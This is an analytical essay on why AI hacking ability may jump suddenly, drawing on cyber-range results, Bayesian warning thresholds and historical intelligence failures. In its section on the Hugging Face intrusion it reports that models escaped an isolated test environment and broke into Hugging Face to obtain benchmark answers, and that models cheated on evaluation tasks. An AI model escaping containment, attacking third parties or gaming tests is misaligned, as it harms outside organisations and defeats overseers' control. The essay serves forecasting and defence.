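An attacker who fails at a step can often try again. A model with a 0.7 chance of passing each step, and only one try at each, completes all 32 steps in about one of every 90,000 attacks. With three tries at each step, it fails a step only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027. Its chance of passing each step rises to 0.973, and its chance of completing the attack rises to 42%.

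| Success per try | Whole attack, one try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.001% | 5% | 42% |
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 92% | over 99% |

Retries also shorten the period in which successive models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. If horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models with one try per step would take about 28 months to go from finishing 5% of attacks to finishing 95%. With three tries per step on a 32-step attack, they would take about 11 months. Both periods are inferred from the chain formula and are not AISI estimates.

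Even an 11-month rise is too slow to explain the results on Zero Energy. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while two models released later the same year succeeded in every completed run. Perhaps the models could retry far more than three times, or ability was growing faster than the February trend. Sol may also have lacked one skill that the range required.

### Where the chain formula fails

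That last possibility breaks the assumption that all steps are equally hard. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run on The Last Ones by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps. But those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated an expert would need for the whole range (it later raised the estimate to 20 hours). If one step is much harder than the rest, overall success depends mainly on that step. A model's success rate will jump when it learns that step, even if it hasn't improved at anything else, and a rising average across the other steps can't be used to predict when this will happen.

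Steps may also succeed or fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one hidden factor, fixed at the start of a campaign, decides whether all attempts succeed or all fail. The chance of completing two steps is then the same as the chance of completing one. By the same logic, if each of 32 steps had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 90%, not the 3% a forecaster would get by multiplying the probabilities.

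Retries help less, however, when failures are correlated, because a model that doesn't know a technique will probably fail on the third try as it did on the first. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each task as having its own probability of success, since an average over tasks hides the differences between them. A model that always completes 70% of the steps and never completes the other 30% has an average success rate of 0.7, but retrying will never get it to the end.

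A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers and found that it then made more mistakes. Making models larger did not fix this, but recent reasoning models seem not to have the problem. An improvement of that kind might cause a jump by itself, since it would simultaneously lengthen every chain of steps a model can complete.

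Researchers still disagree about how failure builds up over a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work, which would give each model a half-life. Ord later abandoned this idea, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds, so models do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than a constant rate would suggest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same curve.

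Still, the simple formula is often a reasonable approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 36 combinations of model and task, and in 28 of them success fell as tasks got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. In the rest, strong models tended to stay almost perfect up to some critical length and then fail abruptly. The tasks involved business decisions, so the proportion may differ for hacking.

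Retries help an attacker most when a failure leaves earlier progress intact. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages, where a model fails all ten of its trials at each stage. If every failure would send an attacker back to the beginning, a tester can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages is at most 1%. If the attacker would keep its progress, the tester can conclude this for only 10 attempts.

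A hacker usually keeps some progress after a failed step. A stolen password, for example, still works until someone changes it. RAND saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. A defender who notices the intruder and rebuilds the affected machines erases much of that progress. Retries therefore probably help more on a cyber range without active defenders than on a closely monitored network.

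A jump caused by a long chain of steps is fairly predictable if testers publish how many steps models complete as well as whether they finish. AISI reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Over those eighteen months, a count of finished attacks would have stayed at zero. Separate tests of each skill are a poorer guide. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

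### Is the jump only in the measure?

AI researchers had already debated a similar problem, but they were comparing models by size instead of release date. In 2022 Wei and others described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and which appeared suddenly above a certain size. In 2023 Schaeffer and others replied that the suddenness might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they argued that the same models' scores jumped on measures such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, but improved predictably on smoother measures.

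*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the mechanism with an underlying score that rises smoothly with a model's scale, *s*:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

If a test reports only whether *z* is above a pass mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, even though *z* has changed gradually. A long answer that must be right in every part resembles a 32-step attack, and Schaeffer and others found apparent jumps on long answers.

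After later work, their explanation still holds in many cases but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, criticises their statistical criterion for emergence. By that criterion, four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have counted as showing emergence.

Other researchers replaced the all-or-nothing measures and still found jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on multiple-choice exams over the course of training. Even the probability a model gave to the right answer began to improve only after its pretraining loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the results fell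 into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, and notes that Schaeffer and others had allowed for some real discontinuities.

Genuinely sudden learning therefore seems possible. It would be the hardest cause of a jump to foresee, because even the smoother measure would give no warning. But these studies used exams, arithmetic and small models, so they are weak evidence that the 2026 models' hacking ability jumped for this reason.

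The all-or-nothing measure can be the right one for harm, even where a smoother measure removes the jump. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps and never reaches the server that manages everybody's accounts does not control the network. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is about both the mathematical form of a measure and what the measure means for actual mastery of a task. One of the two ways for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is to carry out a complete attack.

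Steady progress can also produce a sudden jump by lowering the cost of a successful attack. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10, a successful attack costs about $330 at a 3% success rate and about $19 at a 52% rate. Many targets not worth attacking at $330 would be worth attacking at $19.

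Counting only finished attacks leaves out some harm, since an intruder can steal files or do damage long before taking over everything. That count is still the better guide to how dangerous a model is now, but the number of completed steps is more useful for predicting how dangerous the next model will be.

### Larger token budgets

A model with more tokens can try more lines of attack and retry failed steps. Until late 2025, extra tokens made little difference because most models soon lost track of what they were doing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this had changed, based on tests by the institute and Irregular. Each ran part of its private test set on older models and on models released in November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Software summarised earlier work so that a model could continue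 after its working memory filled up.

The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling.

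AISI found the same logarithmic relationship on its ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the model. AISI saw no plateau across seven models released over eighteen months.

A logarithmic curve is smooth, but the ability people observe can still jump when somebody increases the budget a lot at once. A tester may switch from a small budget to a large one, or a criminal group may spend far more than any tester did. People who have seen only the low-budget results will then be surprised by an ability that the model had all along.

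Newer models make this surprise larger. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens. In most of the subject areas it tested, newer models gained more from large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget misses a growing part of what models can do.

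Larger token budgets do not always help much. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. On a software repair benchmark, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points, so very large budgets may be unusually helpful in hacking. AISI cautions that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software, and that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

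Of all the causes, a larger token budget is the easiest to anticipate. A tester can run the same model at several budgets, plot its performance, and extrapolate at least a short way. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, although the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeated attempts. Larger budgets cannot explain why Mythos Preview was above AISI's trend line for time horizons, because AISI kept the budget for that line fixed.

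### Later checkpoints

A company may keep training a model after giving outsiders a copy to test. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the version AISI first tested, and it also finished the industrial range. AISI concluded that a notable jump can happen without a new release.

A trend chart usually plots each model once, at a single date, but here two versions with the same name had different capabilities. An organisation that based its plans on the first test result would have been out of date within weeks, with no new product announcement to prompt it to check again.

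The developer is in the best position to foresee such a jump because it can test every checkpoint during training, but even the developer may get little notice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in Astra, an unreleased model. The company had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not say what it had expected, but if it had foreseen the result well in advance, it would probably have had those controls in place already.

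Outsiders can foresee much less. They can assume that a model still in training will improve, but they can't tell by how much unless the company lets them test it again.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Benchmarks on which models already scored near the maximum understated the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If a model scores 94%, its successor can score at most six points higher, however much better it is. Faulty questions reduce that margin further. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, are too vague for a model to identify the right flaw.

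In Irregular's results, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra depended heavily on the test. The two models had similar scores on the short network attacks, but on the easy tasks in FrontierCyber, which uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, Sol scored 14% and Astra 63%. Across all of FrontierCyber, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86.

If testers have only the easier kind of test, they can't see further progress until somebody builds a harder one, and then it appears all at once. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* observes that many tests of single hacking skills are becoming saturated just as models learn to combine those skills into full operations. The tests are therefore becoming less useful as small differences between models become important, because those differences compound over the steps of an operation.

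A test that is too hard also hides progress. Zero Energy did so while every model failed it, and FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges do too, since neither Sol nor Astra solved any of them.

Progress looks more gradual on a set of tasks with a wide range of difficulty, such as CyScenarioBench, which counts only complete successes. The scores Epoch AI collected were 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra later reached 59%. Those are large steps, but nobody following them would have thought that long attacks had suddenly become possible.

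Anyone who reads the scores can see when they are close to the maximum, and should then expect some progress that the test can't measure. The size of that progress is unknown until a harder test exists.

### Models kept inside companies

A company can use and test a model long before the public sees it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* that in June 2026 OpenAI at first showed GPT-5.6 Sol only to a vetted few, at the US government's request. By early August, OpenAI was already testing Astra. People who judged AI by the products they could buy saw the difference between the two models only when Astra came out. OpenAI then described Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level.

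Progress doesn't have to speed up to shock outsiders. If horizons double every 4.7 months and outsiders see nothing new for six months, the next model they see will have a horizon about 2.4 times as long as the last one's. Outsiders therefore see sudden jumps even when progress inside the company is steady.

However, a delay in outside testing can put a model above the trend, and so produce a jump in the strict sense, only if the delay gets shorter. If outsiders always see models six months late, their trend line is also six months late but has the same slope. If a company that used to wait six months lets outsiders test a model after two, that model will appear four months ahead of the trend. This could account for part of Mythos Preview's lead if Anthropic showed that model to outsiders sooner after training than companies usually had, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

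The developer's staff can anticipate this kind of jump, and government testers with early access may learn of it before release. Everyone else must rely on what companies choose to announce. OpenAI's post of 7 August warned the public that a much stronger model was coming but gave no test scores, so readers could not tell how large the jump would be.

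## Are the signs visible beforehand, or only in hindsight?

People who review a surprise nearly always find that somebody had evidence of it beforehand. Whether that evidence could have supported a warning depends partly on how often similar evidence appears and nothing happens, but reviewers rarely count those cases. Scholars have debated this question longest in the case of Pearl Harbor.

### What Washington knew in 1941

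When Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were already reading secret Japanese messages in an operation known as MAGIC. Navy radio stations were following Japan's ships by their transmissions, and the press was reporting well on the collapse of relations with Japan. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter concluded in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that the United States had never before had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy.

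But the evidence was scattered among several government agencies, and nobody ever had all of it at once. Only a few senior officials saw the MAGIC messages. They saw them too briefly to study them, and each assumed the others would read them the same way. They did not know the date of the attack or the full list of targets, and they misjudged how much risk Japan was willing to take.

The relevant evidence was also mixed with a great deal of irrelevant material. Washington was receiving a mass of reports about the war in Europe. Other evidence pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and Japan was running a deception programme. American forces had already gone on alert three times that year, in June, July and October. Wohlstetter thought the surprise was due more to this abundance of irrelevant material than to any shortage of relevant material.

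The silence of the Japanese carriers shows how ambiguous a single signal could be. After 26 November, they were crossing the Pacific with their radios off, and the Navy's stations heard nothing from them. Naval intelligence concluded that the carriers were in their home ports, which was a reasonable explanation for the silence.

Once people know the outcome, they find it hard to imagine this confusion. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, compared the historian to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then easily picks out the clues. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted on the business blog SKMurphy (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the government had not been asleep but had expected war in the wrong place. On 27 November the Navy had sent its commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and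 possibly Borneo. Japan attacked the first two on the opening day of the war and Borneo about a week later, but the warning had not mentioned Pearl Harbor.

Schelling called the underlying fault "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few familiar dangers. He thought planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they have never examined looks strange, so they judge it unlikely and see no need to examine it.

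In March 1941 the army and navy air commanders in Hawaii wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters before American intelligence gave any warning. An official inquiry later held that, with more imagination, "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely target, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The commanders' study suggests that some officers had imagined such an attack, but none of the last estimates written before it happened listed Pearl Harbor.

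Wohlstetter concluded that governments must learn to live with uncertainty and make plans that work without advance notice. In the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, L. B. Kirkpatrick admired the book but thought this conclusion too gloomy, because the United States had since built the central analysis it lacked in 1941. Central analysis should help when the evidence is scattered, but it helps less if the assembled evidence looks much the same in years when nothing happens.

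### What a sign is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Suppose that the chance of a jump in AI hacking ability in any given quarter is 10%. Suppose also that a certain sign appears before 80% of jumps, and in 20% of the quarters that have no jump. If the sign appears, the probability of a jump becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

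The sign is four times as common before a jump as at other times, and seeing it triples the probability of a jump. A jump is still less likely than not, because quarters without one are so common that the fifth of them that show the sign outnumber all the quarters with a jump. If the sign does not appear, the probability falls to just under 3%.

A second sign with the same rates raises the probability from 31% to 64%, provided that it is independent of the first. Signs are often not independent. If two newspapers repeat the same leak, for example, the second report adds no evidence. In a milder case, suppose that once the first sign has appeared, the second follows in 90% of the quarters with a jump and 60% of those without. The probability then rises only to 40%, so an analyst who treats the two signs as independent and arrives at 64% will be far too confident.

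Somebody must also decide how much evidence should set off an alarm. An alarm followed by a jump is a hit, a jump without an alarm is a miss, and an alarm with no jump is a false alarm. Over 100 quarters with ten jumps and two independent signs, three possible rules would on average produce these results:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
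|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign appears | 9.6 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 23% |
| One chosen sign appears | 8 | 2 | 18 | 31% |
| Both signs appear | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 64% |

Changing the rule only exchanges misses for false alarms. To have fewer of both, an analyst needs better signs.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If an alarm costs *C* whether or not a jump follows, and a timely alarm prevents a loss of *L*, then raising it is worthwhile when the probability of a jump is greater than *C*/*L*. If the alarm costs half of what it could save, the threshold is 50%, and only two independent signs are enough. If it costs a fifth, one sign will do. If it costs a twentieth, the threshold is 5%, which is below the 10% that the analyst started with, so people should prepare without waiting for any sign at all. (The true cost of a false alarm may be higher than it looks if people then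 ignore the next one.)

These figures are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with real ones for AI because there have been too few jumps. But they illustrate why anyone who claims a warning was missed must show more than that the sign was there before the event.

### When a very small probability is enough

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies this reasoning to Pearl Harbor. It models an American naval analyst who, starting on 27 November 1941, must decide every twelve hours whether to warn of an attack or wait for more evidence.

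The model divides the Pacific into triangles and tracks the probability that the Japanese carriers are in each one. It starts with the carriers in Japan, where the Navy had last heard them. Blum and Paté-Cornell used documents of the time to estimate what American planners should have believed about the carriers' next target. They gave Manila Bay, in the Philippines, about 86% and Oahu about 10%, and split the rest among four other places.

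The analyst then hears nothing for one half-day after another. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged that carriers would be silent 80% of the time in home waters or on the open ocean, 50% of the time near a likely target, and only 20% of the time near the Chinese coast or Japan's island bases in the central Pacific. Each silent half-day therefore makes an attack on Manila a little less likely, since carriers bound for the Philippines should have arrived by now, and an attack on Oahu a little more likely, since the route there crosses open ocean. The silence was weak evidence of danger, though naval intelligence took it as reassurance.

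But it was very weak evidence. On 5 December, after nine days of silence, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was about 0.5%. Even on 6 December, its estimate for the following week was only 2.5%. An analyst who reported only the most likely outcome would therefore not have mentioned Hawaii.

Yet in the model, the best choice is to warn Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the probability was too small to show on the chart. This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that a surprise attack on the fleet would do 100,000 times as much harm as an alert. By the simple rule above, the threshold for warning would then be 0.001 percent.

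Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that no document records such costs and that the figures rest on their own "sense of history". The result also depends on which targets the model includes. An army analysis of July 1941 listed Japan's likely objectives without mentioning Hawaii, and Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because other reports had cautioned that Japan might act "unpredictably". An analyst in 1941 who left Oahu out would have got no warning from the model, however long the silence lasted, so Schelling's problem arises before any calculation. Blum and Paté-Cornell also acknowledge that the model can't show analysts that their starting beliefs are wrong, and that it can only warn of crises somebody has already imagined.

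Their model also assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alarm may be premature but never false. That was a fair assumption about Japan in late 1941, but it would be a poor one for jumps in AI ability, because a year might pass with only steady progress. The useful part of their work for AI is the argument about weighing precautions against possible losses. If a precaution takes little money or effort and the possible loss is enormous, analysts should report even a danger they consider unlikely, along with its probability.

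### Do signals stand out before a failure?

Many scholars have assumed that the signs are always there beforehand. James Wirtz, a political scientist, named this belief the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". In Wohlstetter's version, a few revealing messages are hidden among many irrelevant ones. The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 popularised a second version, in which no single message is revealing but someone who "connected the dots" would have seen a pattern.

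In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) tested both versions on cables to and from American diplomatic posts. They chose two 1979 events that surprised Washington, the fall of the Shah of Iran in February and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December. After removing duplicates and unreadable texts, they had about 31,000 cables on Iran and 14,000 on Afghanistan, going back to 1973. They used the quiet years up to the mid-1970s as a comparison, which most studies of failure lack.

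They used a language model to turn each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings have similar numbers. To look for signals in the noise, they searched 90-day windows for cables that resembled none of their neighbours. The settings affect how many cables this method selects, so they ran it with nine combinations of settings and kept the cables that at least three combinations selected. To look for connected dots, they calculated the average meaning of each month's cables and how widely they were spread around it, then searched for months when either measure changed abruptly.

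The method found unusual cables throughout the period, with no cluster before the crises and slightly more in the first half. One from 1978 reported that Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who would replace the Shah, was getting arms from Libya. It looks ominous now, but the method also picked out cables from 1973 and 1976 about student protests and labour unrest in Iran, which led to nothing comparable.

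Abrupt changes in the cables gave somewhat more support to the idea that analysts could have pieced the signs together beforehand. These changes became more frequent in the Afghan cables as 1979 approached, and were noticeable in the Iranian cables from late 1977, more than a year before the Shah fell. But they were no larger than earlier fluctuations, so an analyst would have had little reason to treat them as special.

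Unusual cables were about as common in quiet years as before a disaster, so by Bayes' rule, seeing one would leave a 10% estimated chance of disaster at 10%. This is the most direct evidence available that hindsight exaggerates how visible the signs were. But it covers only two cases and one stream of documents, and Kern and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they could not say exactly when success ended and failure began.

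The study's measure of a signal is also open to question. A cable can be unusual without being informative, and one of the strongest outliers concerned the trade in dried apricots. A worse problem may be that informative cables are not always unusual. If twenty diplomats had all sent alarming reports in the same month, those cables would have resembled each other, and the method would probably not have picked out any of them. Only the test for abrupt changes could have detected the surge.

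The division into quiet and dangerous years raises another doubt. Some unusual cables from 1974 and 1975 described instability under Afghanistan's ruler, Mohammed Daoud, and growing Soviet influence over his army. Kern and colleagues think analysts were right not to raise an alarm, because the regime didn't collapse in the mid-1970s. But in April 1978, communists killed Daoud and took power. Cables that were noise for predicting the next few months could therefore have been a strategic warning to someone planning several years ahead.

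The signs of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may have been visible beforehand. Copple cites scholars who hold that American intelligence clearly warned of the invasion, but that American leaders, who were pursuing other policies, did not take the warning in. If so, we can learn little from the cables about why Washington was surprised. Iran is the better test. In May 1977 the State Department judged the Shah stronger than at any time in his 26-year rule, and the American ambassador did not report seriously on his possible fall until November 1978.

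Kern and colleagues suggest an experiment to avoid hindsight. One group of analysts would secretly label signals as they arrived, before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers would later compare the group's judgements with those of a second group that had worked without the concept of signals. Nobody has run this experiment on diplomatic cables. It would be easier to run on AI, where new test results arrive every few weeks and the outcome is usually known within months.

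### General warnings and specific ones

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared intelligence failures with successes and found that general warnings precede most disasters. In the successes, there was also precise intelligence about the particular attack, and leaders were ready to act on it. Dahl rejects the idea that warnings fail because they get lost in noise or because analysts lack imagination.

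Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, fought half a year later. In the months after December 1941, Navy codebreakers in Hawaii learned to read part of Japan's main naval code. They concluded that Japan was planning a major attack on the base at Midway Island, and Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the fleet, believed them. They anticipated this attack because they had found a better source, not because they had become more imaginative.

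*Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) describes the same pattern before the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2019, three organisations held an exercise in which a new coronavirus spread worldwide. The US Director of National Intelligence had warned that January that the country was vulnerable to a large outbreak of disease, but the same testimony also covered cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. In Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19*, Dahl asks where a policymaker who wanted to act on such a list would have started. Specific information was also scarce. A US Senate committee found that in January and February 2020, official surveillance missed at least half of the cases that entered the country.

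Bayes' rule explains why general warnings have so little effect. American intelligence chiefs have often included disease in their annual testimony, so a mention in any one year isn't evidence that an outbreak is more likely that year than in others. The warning may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to act now instead of next year.

How specific a warning must be depends on who receives it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* notes that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, whereas police officers have to build a case for a court and often set ambiguous reports aside. Dahl's cases include both. Defenders of computer networks are probably closer to the commanders, though this is an inference. A general warning that attacks will soon become cheaper and more frequent is enough to justify installing security updates and keeping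 backups, which are useful whenever an attack comes. Shutting down a hospital's network for a weekend would require a much more specific warning.

### The signs before Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview's results in April 2026 followed a series of public signs. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a US policy institute, describes several of them. The reasons for doubt in the table are inferences about what a sensible reader might have thought at the time.

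| Date | Public sign | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of an espionage operation | People still ran the operation, and the account came from the company that sells the model |
| January 2026 | Heelan gets two models to write over 40 working exploits | One person's experiment, with six scenarios |
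| Early 2026 | A lone attacker reportedly uses AI to break into nine Mexican government organisations | Weakly defended networks fall to ordinary attackers too |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 finds over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software | A bigger search finds more flaws, whatever the model |
| Before 7 April 2026 | A draft text by Anthropic about Mythos leaks | Companies praise their own products |

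These signs were surrounded by noise. Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's corporate range, and IAPS notes that on long operations models repeated approaches that had already failed. Someone who read only that result could have concluded that complete attacks were still some way off. But small models had been finishing other ranges since late 2024 with purpose-built supporting software. An analyst who treated each of those successes as a breakthrough would have raised several alarms before the one that mattered.

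The signs were strong evidence that AI would soon be able to carry out serious attacks, and they agreed with the trend lines. They were much weaker evidence of a jump, because steady progress at the existing rate would have produced all of them except the leak. Suppose that signs like these appear in 90% of the quarters that precede a jump and in 75% of other quarters. Seeing them would then raise the probability of a jump from 10% to only about 12%.

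The five signs were also not independent. Three came from Anthropic, and a reader who distrusted the company would have discounted all three together. The flaws Opus 4.6 found and its progress on AISI's range were two measurements of the same model, so they were not two separate reasons to expect a stronger one.

The leaked draft comes closest to what Dahl means by a specific warning, because it concerned the actual model that was about to appear. But it was also the last sign to arrive, so even a security team that believed it at once would have had little time to act before the announcement.

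The best evidence was inside the company. According to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the models that AI companies were using internally in early 2026 were about two months ahead of those available to the public. Anthropic's staff could test Mythos itself, while AISI had a trend line that had recently steepened. As in 1941, the evidence was divided among different people. Schelling compared some intelligence to a string of pearls too precious to wear, because it is too sensitive to give to the people who need it. A company's unpublished test results could also be too sensitive to share, since they are commercially valuable and might help attackers.

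### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were supposed to be working on a hacking benchmark in an isolated environment. They escaped it and targeted Hugging Face because they had worked out that it stored the benchmark's answers. No one had directed them to do this. CNAS reports that the damage was limited to some internal datasets and login credentials, and that Hugging Face then revoked the credentials.

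A day after the disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but that nobody should have been surprised that the models could do it. By then, Sol could consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network. In Irregular's tests, it had also found several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Sol was far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, as Mythos had been.

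Epoch AI's argument is about ability, but there had also been signs of the behaviour. AISI had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task, tried to get into the testing system and set off a security alert. METR had found that leading models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on its hardest tasks. Anyone who considered these results together with the hacking scores could have foreseen that a model might one day break out of a test to cheat on it, but not that it would involve Hugging Face or happen in July.

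An explanation written the day after an event deserves some suspicion, because its author already knows which results to pick out. The same signs were presumably present during many other tests that ended without a break-in, so they would have justified only a low probability of one in any particular week. But even a low probability may have been enough to justify stricter isolation and closer monitoring of a test. These precautions are small burdens compared with an intrusion into another company, and they work whichever target a model attacks.

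OpenAI had isolated the models, so it had evidently considered that they might reach beyond the test. Its monitoring was less adequate. According to CNAS, the available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not know what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion. One OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". If that is right, the most specific warnings had already occurred inside OpenAI, where hardly anyone else could have counted them.

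## Why do experts explain away the evidence?

People can have good evidence of a danger and still conclude that nothing is coming if they hold a belief that makes the evidence seem harmless. The standard example is the Yom Kippur War, which began on 6 October 1973 when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel.

### The concept

Israeli intelligence worked from an informal checklist, later called "the concept". According to Copple, it assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to prevent an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt. Israel also expected 48 hours' clear notice of any attack, enough time to call up its reserves.

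According to Uri Bar-Joseph's history *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), this belief came from an excellent Egyptian source and accurately described the thinking of Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, until late 1972, when he decided to fight without the aircraft. Egypt's doctrine required a war to open with air strikes on the enemy's airfields, but its planners thought they would lose too many aircraft in such strikes and chose to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, was watching Egyptian airfields for signs of the air campaign and believed that Egypt's air force could not act before the winter.

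Egypt had also held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, partly to get Israel used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, it said it was calling up reservists for the latest exercise, and on 4 October it said 20,000 of them could go home. An analyst who accepted the concept would see the troops as part of an exercise and the release of the reservists as confirmation.

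In a paper circulated on 5 October and later quoted by the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, military intelligence acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment looked like preparation for an attack. It still rated the probability of war as low because it believed Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces. A junior officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, had written two papers that week saying that the exercise might be cover for a war, but a superior did not pass them on.

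### Using one belief twice

It is often reasonable to doubt a report that conflicts with a well-supported belief. The mistake is to count that belief twice, first in the starting estimate and again when judging the strength of new evidence. Suppose analysts who accept the concept put the chance of war this month at 1%. They then see troop movements that are 20 times as likely before a war as at other times. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should rise to about 17%. But if they rely on the concept to conclude that the movements are probably an exercise, they may treat the movements as only twice as likely before a war and arrive at 2%.

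These figures are invented, and Egypt's yearly exercises had made troop movements a weaker sign of attack than they seem in hindsight. But each exercise that ended without an attack also made the belief seem more credible. So did the events of May 1973, when Israel mobilised against Zeira's advice and Egypt did not attack.

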